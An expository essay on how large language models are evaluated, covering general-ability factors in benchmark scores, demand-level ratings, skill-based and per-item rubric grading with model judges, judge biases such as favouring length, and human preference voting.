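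If benchmark scores rise and fall together because they reflect a general ability, a model with high scores should also handle a request that no benchmark covers. If they do so because developers work on many tasks at once, success on that request depends on whether a developer worked on something similar, and a fixed set of benchmarks would not reveal that nobody had.

One way to find out is to give models an unusual test and see whether the general factor predicts their scores. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, and ten models' average scores had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as we would expect if the general factor extends to unusual tests. But the correlation was only 0.09 for one part, in which models saw a grid of shapes with one missing and had to choose the missing shape from eight options. With so few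 models, the true correlation for that part could be much higher, so neither result is conclusive.

### One leader in forty

Much larger samples also support something between a single ability and a collection of separate ones. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks. They compared several explanations for why models got particular questions right or wrong. The one they preferred combined a general factor, $\theta_0$, with a separate factor, $\theta_k$, for each benchmark $k$. A model's chance of answering question $j$ correctly is then

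$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j\theta_0+c_j\theta_k-b_j)}}$$

where $b_j$ reflects the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ and $c_j$ are the weights of the two factors. On answers they had held back, this version separated right from wrong with a score of 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A version with only the general factor scored 0.90. One factor therefore does most of the work, but it leaves out something real.

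The separate factor for IFEval, which tests whether models follow word limits and similar requirements, is the most relevant to composite requests. Larger models had a clear advantage on the general factor but none on the IFEval factor, which depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model. Some tuning associated with better instruction-following was also associated with worse results on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Two models with the same general score could therefore differ a lot in how reliably they keep an explanation under 80 words.

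Krakauer makes a stronger claim, that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. After subtracting the general factor from the scores on five benchmarks, he found that the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24. But the subtraction would produce a negative figure anyway. If the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark must be offset by lower ones on the others. For $K$ benchmarks, the average correlation has to be about $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.25 for five.

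Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor alone, after adjusting for differences such as who had submitted each model. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. Only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% kept its place in that group. Many entries on this leaderboard are slightly altered copies of the same few models, so the top models' scores were probably close to begin with. Still, most people consult a leaderboard to find the best model, and a high overall correlation does little to identify it.

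### What a ranking can't tell the user

The reply answers part of the FLASK argument. Someone who wants a model that handles a wide mix of requests well can use a fixed set of benchmarks, and adding another hundred would probably have little effect on which model they choose. This is consistent with the results on mixed tasks, where all the models lost accuracy but their ranking stayed nearly the same.

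The Epoch index doesn't help someone who has to judge a reply, because its formula includes the model and the benchmark but nothing about what the model wrote. GPT-5's capability is 2.65 whether it answers the savings request with two pages of algebra or with the perfect 56-word explanation. Like a preference score, the index can't show whether a bad reply was wrong, too long or too difficult.

A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough. If every model's success rate at writing for children were a tenth of its success rate at mathematics, the two would be perfectly correlated. The model that ranked first in mathematics would also rank first in writing for children, but even if it solved every mathematics problem, it would fail nine out of ten writing tasks.

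Ho and colleagues say that their rankings broadly match users' experience, such as in placing GPT-5 above o3. This is a reasonable check on the order of well-known models, but it doesn't measure user satisfaction. Time horizons and agent tests are closer to real work than multiple-choice questions, but they still rely on tasks that someone chose and can score. Users' preferences may also depend on things that most benchmarks don't measure, such as tone or length. And two scores that correlate across hundreds of models may still diverge when a developer changes one model. Pyatkin and colleagues found, for example, that training for IFEval lowered a model's AlpacaEval score.

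### Rating what each item demands

The ADeLe Team's more basic objection to the general factor is that factor analysis can detect an ability only if models differ in it. If every current model were equally bad at writing for ten-year-olds, that ability wouldn't show up, however much it mattered to users. The results also change as researchers add models and benchmarks, which may be why different studies have found one, two or three main abilities.

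The team's alternative, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), starts with a fixed list of abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, verbal expression and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high demand). On a sample of items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on.

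A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on items where no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. Its accuracy on the items used for that estimate was 62%, but would fall below 40% if someone added many more copies of the hardest items. Its ability would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at each level wouldn't change.

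Putting abilities and demands on the same scales makes failures easier to explain. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 facing an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Despite its high average ability, the model will probably fail because the item demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

For more precise predictions, they trained a small program for each of 15 models. Each program used the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. The table shows how well the programs told correct answers from incorrect ones, the same test used for Stanford CRFM's Rasch model.

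| Items to predict | Correct item ranked higher |
|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 84% |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 81% |
| Items from unfamiliar benchmarks | 75% |

Predicting from a model's average accuracy can score no better than 50% on this test, because it gives every item the same chance of being answered correctly. ADeLe can make a prediction for a request that nobody has sent before, because it needs only the text of the question and the ratings. The Rasch model needs other models' answers to the same question.

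This comes closer than any general factor to evaluating arbitrary instructions. A rater could give the savings request moderate levels for quantitative reasoning and verbal expression, and the program could estimate whether a model would succeed. But few of the 16,108 items require much verbal expression. Writing for a 12-year-old also requires understanding other people's minds, and only about 300 items were usable for measuring that. The drop to 75% on unfamiliar benchmarks suggests that predictions are less reliable for requests unlike those in the collection. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and the best still solved many items at level 5, so testing newer models would require harder items.

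Zhou and colleagues could train the program only because a grader had already marked every answer right or wrong. The program also makes its prediction before the model replies, so its estimate for the savings request would be the same whether the model then wrote a clear explanation or two pages of algebra.

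## Does choosing the criteria separately for each instruction work better?

Unlike ADeLe, FLASK grades the reply itself. For each instruction, a model picks the skills that matter most, and a judge scores the reply only on those skills.

### FLASK step by step

Ye and colleagues collected 1,740 items from 122 existing datasets, taking at most 20 from any dataset that covers a single task. Each item has an instruction and a reference answer. They gave GPT-4 both, along with definitions of the twelve skills, and had it choose the three skills most essential to the instruction. GPT-4 also labelled the item's domain, such as health or coding, and its difficulty, from 1 for simple everyday knowledge to 5 for expert knowledge.

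A judge, either a person or a model, grades each reply using the instruction, the reference answer and a scoring guide for each of the three skills. The guide describes what a reply must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. A model judge must explain its reasoning before it gives a score. Averaging the scores by skill, domain or difficulty shows where the tested model is weak.

For 89 of the hardest items, the criteria are more specific. GPT-4 wrote a checklist of up to five questions for each item, and the researchers removed duplicates and questions unrelated to the chosen skills. The judge then gave a score from 1 to 5 for each question.

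The breakdown by skill can be useful. Vicuna-13B and WizardLM-13B, two small models trained on GPT-3.5's replies, nearly matched GPT-3.5 on readability and conciseness but were far behind on logic and factual knowledge. A single overall score would have hidden that they had learned GPT-3.5's style much better than its substance.

To grade the savings request this way, someone would first have to write a reference answer, such as the 56-word explanation. GPT-4 might then choose logical correctness, comprehension and readability as the three skills to grade, leaving out conciseness even though the user set a word limit. A careful judge could still mark down a long reply under comprehension, which covers the instruction's explicit requirements, but with a limit of three skills, such omissions are likely whenever a request has four or five requirements.

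Human raters accepted 95% of the skills GPT-4 chose, so it rarely picked an irrelevant one. Because the raters reviewed only those skills, the figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4 left out a skill that the instruction needed.

### How closely the scores matched people's

Ten students at KAIST graded replies from four models (GPT-3.5, Bard, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B) to 200 of the items, with three students grading each item. The table shows how well several automatic methods correlated with the students' scores, using Spearman (rank) and Pearson (linear) correlation.

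| Method | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.333 | 0.289 |
| GPT-3.5, one overall score | 0.360 | 0.450 |
| GPT-3.5, skill scores | 0.424 | 0.449 |
| Claude, one overall score | 0.352 | 0.391 |
| Claude, skill scores | 0.432 | 0.458 |
| GPT-4, one overall score | 0.641 | 0.673 |
| GPT-4, skill scores | 0.680 | 0.732 |
| GPT-4, skill scores without scoring guides | 0.646 | 0.696 |
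| GPT-4, skill scores without the reference answer | 0.516 | 0.566 |

Most of FLASK's advantage over ROUGE-L comes from using GPT-4 as the judge. With GPT-4, FLASK beats ROUGE-L by 0.347 on the rank correlation, but GPT-4 giving one overall score already beats ROUGE-L by 0.308, or 89% of that gain. Separate skill scores add the other 0.039. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the judge improves the rank correlation of the skill scores by 0.256, four times as much as GPT-3.5 gained from switching to skill scores. That switch did not improve GPT-3.5's linear correlation.

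The rank correlation rose for all three judges, so skill scores probably help a little. Even that small gain is hard to interpret, because Ye and colleagues compared every method with the students' separate skill scores, copying the overall score to each skill. Suppose the students give one reply 5 for correctness and 3 for conciseness, and another reply 3 and 5. A judge that gives both replies 4 overall matches the students' average exactly, but its copied scores of 4, 4, 4 and 4 can't follow the students' 5, 3, 3 and 5. The comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that a judge's skill scores predict the students' skill scores better than its overall score does. A fairer test of overall quality would average each judge's skill scores and compare the result with the students' average.

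A more serious gap is that none of these methods uses a fixed set of skills. Ye and colleagues argue that the criteria should change with the instruction, so the natural comparison is a judge that scores every reply on the same skills. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing skills for each instruction from the benefit of giving several scores instead of one.

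Removing the reference answer lowers the correlation with human ratings by 0.164, about four times what the skill scores added. FLASK without reference answers does worse than a single overall score with them. New requests don't come with reference answers, so the method is weakest in the situation it was designed for. This may matter less with newer judges, since any leading model of 2026 can work out that \$1,200 grows to \$1,323, but a judge still needs the reference answer for problems it can't solve.

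GPT-4 also judged some skills much better than others. Its scores had a correlation with the students' of 0.896 for logical correctness, 0.747 for factuality, 0.507 for conciseness and 0.223 for readability. The correlation for readability was low partly because the students hardly agreed with one another about it. FLASK is therefore more reliable on the skills that GSM8K and TruthfulQA already try to measure than on the ones that ordinary benchmarks leave out.

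### Padding the replies

Model judges tend to favour long replies. To see whether narrower criteria reduce this bias, Ye and colleagues had GPT-3.5 pad its own replies to the 89 hard items while keeping the content. They then counted how often the judge gave the padded reply the same score as the original. Scores were least stable when the judge gave one overall score, more stable when it scored individual skills, and most stable when it used item-specific checklists.

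The researchers reasonably left out the scores for completeness and conciseness because both should depend on length, but an overall score includes those qualities. This test would therefore count a judge as unstable for correctly marking down a needlessly padded reply, and would give a perfect result to a judge that scored every reply 3. The checklists also produced lower scores in general, and a reply that already has the lowest score can't lose any more for padding.

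The test suggests that padding has less effect on a judge with a narrow question to answer, but it doesn't show that the judge's answers are more accurate. Across twelve models, the score for insightfulness still had a correlation of 0.763 with average reply length, compared with 0.147 for logical correctness. Some of the correlation for insightfulness may be fair, because better models may have more to say.

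### A rubric for every item

The checklists covered only 89 items because they took extra work to write and check. Later benchmarks made them the main method. *The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate rubric for each of 765 items. Several FLASK researchers, including Ye, worked on it, and the paper criticises FLASK for applying twelve high-level criteria to items from existing datasets, which makes it hard to capture what matters in each one. One BiGGen Bench rubric grades replies on whether they predict that Emma will talk Max out of breaking a castle by reminding him of his own experience, a detail that a general scoring guide for comprehension would not include.

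Eighteen of the researchers wrote most of the first 385 items, and native speakers of ten languages wrote the multilingual ones. GPT-4 drafted about as many more, using the human-written items as examples. The researchers then checked items they hadn't written, with two checkers for each item. They revised the items that one checker rejected and dropped the five that both rejected. Each item has a reference answer.

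*SPRI* (2025) summarises the result as a significant improvement in judges' accuracy over both general criteria and FLASK's. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between the judges' scores and human scores for every capability. But significance only rules out a correlation of zero, and even GPT-4's correlation of 0.223 for readability could easily be significant.

OpenAI developed HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations, with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote criteria for a good reply, and a model checks whether each reply meets them.

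OpenAI also had physicians make the same decisions, so we can measure how often they agree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed about 61,000 of these verdicts, covering 34 criteria. Nearly every case had two physicians, and they agreed in 77.5% of cases. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. Physicians said that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time, so two of them answering at random at that rate would agree in $0.77^2 + 0.23^2$, or about 65%, of cases.

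In OpenAI's own analysis, the model judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. Disagreement among physicians limits how well any judge can score on this measure, because no judge can match two physicians who give different answers.

Finding more consistent physicians wouldn't help much, because differences in how strict they were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. When the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty, enough to raise a 20% chance of disagreement to 39%. There was no such increase when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer, more complete conversations would help only a little, because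 Borgohain and Mariathas found that this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Evaluations from 2026 found similar results in other professions. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and three legal experts applied the same rubrics to the same replies. The model and the experts agreed on 79.4% of the individual criteria, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their rankings of models also agreed closely, as we would expect if most of the Qwen model's errors cancel out. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task, based on experts' judgment, and shows its judge examples of experts' grading before it starts.

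### Would the maintainer accept the change?

The most demanding rubrics of this kind are for code. Tests can show that a proposed change to an open-source project works, but the maintainer who decides whether to merge it into the project also cares whether it fits the rest of the code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

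At Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to measure this directly. More than 20 maintainers of well-known projects wrote 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They divided the criteria into blockers, any of which would stop them from merging the change, and less serious points such as readability. If $r_i$ is 1 when the change meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the score is

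$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change fails any blocker} \\ \sum_i w_i r_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one task, the model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test of the output would pass both versions. But if someone later changes where warnings go, only the first line will move. The maintainer made this a blocker, though no general metric for code quality would have included it.

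Programs check as much as possible. For example, FrontierCode runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes hasn't detected the problem. A model judges qualities such as style and design. Another model adapts the tests when a correct solution uses different function names. This addresses the fault that made SWE-bench Verified reject good solutions.

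Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing a rubric is "inherently subjective", and much of the 40 hours goes into looking for its flaws. The task writer acts as a lazy programmer looking for a bad solution that passes, then writes an unusual but valid solution to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it, and four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out. Cognition reports a rate of false passes 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but this relative figure doesn't show how often the rubric's verdict differs from a maintainer's. The tasks are private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check the rubrics.

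Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects than the previous version and has 43% more blockers. Some of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the user reports a bug and similar code nearby has the same bug, a good reply fixes both, even though the user reported only one. The table shows how five of the eight models in Cognition's comparison did on both versions.

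| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, and the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 widened from 10 points to 28. The tasks also became larger, so it isn't clear how much of the change comes from the stricter criteria.

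Adding blockers makes grading errors more serious, because one mistake on a blocker turns a good score into zero. If each blocker has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing a perfect solution, that solution will pass ten blockers 82% of the time, but fourteen only 75% of the time. Checking blockers with programs reduces this risk, but only for requirements that a program can check.

### When the judge is wrong

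A good rubric still needs a judge that applies it correctly. Besides favouring length, model judges tend to favour writing that resembles their own. Ye and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's style to Bard's on some skills, although the students didn't. *Xpertbench* warns that the risk is greater when a model also wrote the criteria, since the rubric may then reward the same habits the judge favours.

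Judges also accept wrong answers. *Xpertbench* cites an earlier test, JudgeBench, in which GPT-4o was given difficult pairs of replies and picked the better one only slightly more often than if it had guessed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models can solve many more problems themselves. The weakness remains because evaluators most want to test the leading models on problems at the edge of what any model can solve, and the judge is usually another of those models.

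Evaluators can try to reduce errors by using several judges and rewriting the rubric until the judges agree. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested clarifying rubrics without any human labels and found that the judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. In FLASK, GPT-4 scored 0.835 for agreement with itself over three runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the students scored only 0.488 for agreement with one another. GPT-4's higher score doesn't show that its judgments were more accurate, because a judge can consistently repeat the same mistake.

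Deleting criteria may work better than rewriting them. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes CalibratedRubric, a method that removes criteria judges can't agree on, and which raised agreement with experts on a set of legal tasks. But this could remove criteria that users care about. In FLASK, readability was the skill on which GPT-4 agreed least with itself, at 0.329, so this kind of filter would probably drop it first. The rubric for the savings request would then no longer include whether a 12-year-old could follow the reply.

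### Scores from different rubrics

A score also depends on how the rubric's author happened to divide up the criteria. Suppose a reply to the savings request gets everything right in simple language but exceeds the word limit, at 200 words. One author might list five equally weighted criteria: the amount after two years, the answer about doubling, an explanation of compounding, simple language and the word limit. Another might split the first criterion into three, for the first year's interest, the second year's interest and the total. A third might use the original five but make the word limit a blocker.

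| Rubric | Criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five criteria | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| First criterion split into three | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Word limit as a blocker | 4 of 5 | 0% |

All three rubrics are defensible, and their writers agree about what the reply did. When every item has its own rubric, a model may score 80% on health questions and 60% on legal ones only because the lawyers wrote stricter criteria. FLASK shows the same effect on real data, where replies to the hard items scored lower with the checklists than with the general scoring guides.

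Comparing two models on the same items avoids most of this problem, because both are graded with the same rubrics. But it doesn't show whether a model is better at law or at medicine, or whether a score of 80% is good enough. Evaluators who write criteria for each instruction therefore still have to combine unlike scores, and they do so through hundreds of small decisions that few readers will see.

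### One vote for the whole reply

An evaluator could avoid rubrics by asking people which of two replies they prefer, as Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena) does. Voters have read the request, so they can judge the replies by criteria that suit it. A parent who asks for help with the savings question can prefer the reply that her child would understand, even though no one has listed that criterion or given it a weight.

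In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared votes with rubrics on 30 legal tasks. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write replies to an excellent, good or intermediate standard of depth, precision, nuance and other qualities. Then 51 practising lawyers either scored replies with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task, or chose the better of two replies. The test of each method was how often it recovered the intended order of quality.

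| | Rubric | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation after pooling the judgments | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Preferences worked much better and took less than half the time. But the correlations of 0.908 and 0.150 exaggerate the difference between the methods, because pooling many judgments magnifies a small advantage, just as averaging does for ROUGE-L. Each pair of quality levels in each task got about 17 votes. If each vote has a 67% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each vote has a 54% chance.

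The better replies also tended to be longer, which further complicates the result. Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker replies to reverse which one was longer and collected another 300 votes. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the preference votes' advantage over chance. Without that share, the votes would be right about 56% of the time, hardly better than the rubrics, although the same correction might lower the rubrics' accuracy too. Favouring length isn't always a mistake, since a thorough legal memo may need to be long, and the researchers don't call the whole effect a bias.

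The intended order isn't a perfect standard either. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, replies from different levels got the same score, and the experiment doesn't show why. The rubrics may have missed real differences in judgment and nuance, or the plainer replies may have covered the same legal points, in which case the equal scores were correct.

Votes seem better for finding out which reply people prefer, and they can reflect qualities, such as persuasiveness, that experts recognise but struggle to put in a rubric. But votes don't show the reason for a preference, as Ye and colleagues complain. If a client's memo loses because it missed a filing deadline, a rubric could record that and a vote can't. The lawyers were also experienced professionals voting on legal work, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on replies to whatever they happen to ask. Someone who asks whether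 \$1,200 will double in ten years may not notice that the more charming reply is wrong.

### Who writes the criteria for the next request?

Choosing three skills from a list takes one call to a model, so FLASK can do it for any number of instructions. The reference answers and detailed rubrics are much harder to extend. If each item took 40 hours to write, as a FrontierCode task does, one person would need more than 200 years to write one for each of FLASK's 11,000 combinations of skill, domain and difficulty.

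A model could write the rubrics instead. *WritingBench*, which covers 100 kinds of writing, has a model generate new criteria for every request. This makes the method nearly as general as the models it tests, but the criteria are worse than those people write. *RubricBench* (2026) compared the same judges with no rubric, with their own rubrics and with rubrics written by people. The judges did better with the human rubrics than with their own, and giving them more computing time to write didn't close the gap. If a model overlooks that a 12-year-old may not know the word "compounded" when it writes the rubric, it will overlook this again when it grades the reply.

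Choosing criteria separately for each instruction lets an evaluator grade the reply to any request by criteria that apply to it, which exact match and ROUGE-L could not offer. Most of the remaining difficulty lies in the rubric and the judge. This is still progress, because an evaluator can check a judge on a small sample and then use it on many more replies. In *LexRubric*, three experts graded 50 items for about \$221 in total, far less than it would cost to have them grade everything.

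Such a check applies only to the kind of work in the sample. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides 2,458 criteria with human verdicts for testing judges, all concerning research reports or coding agents. Before trusting a judge to mark explanations of compound interest written for a 12-year-old, an evaluator would need people to mark some of those explanations, preferably after seeing whether a few 12-year-olds can follow them.
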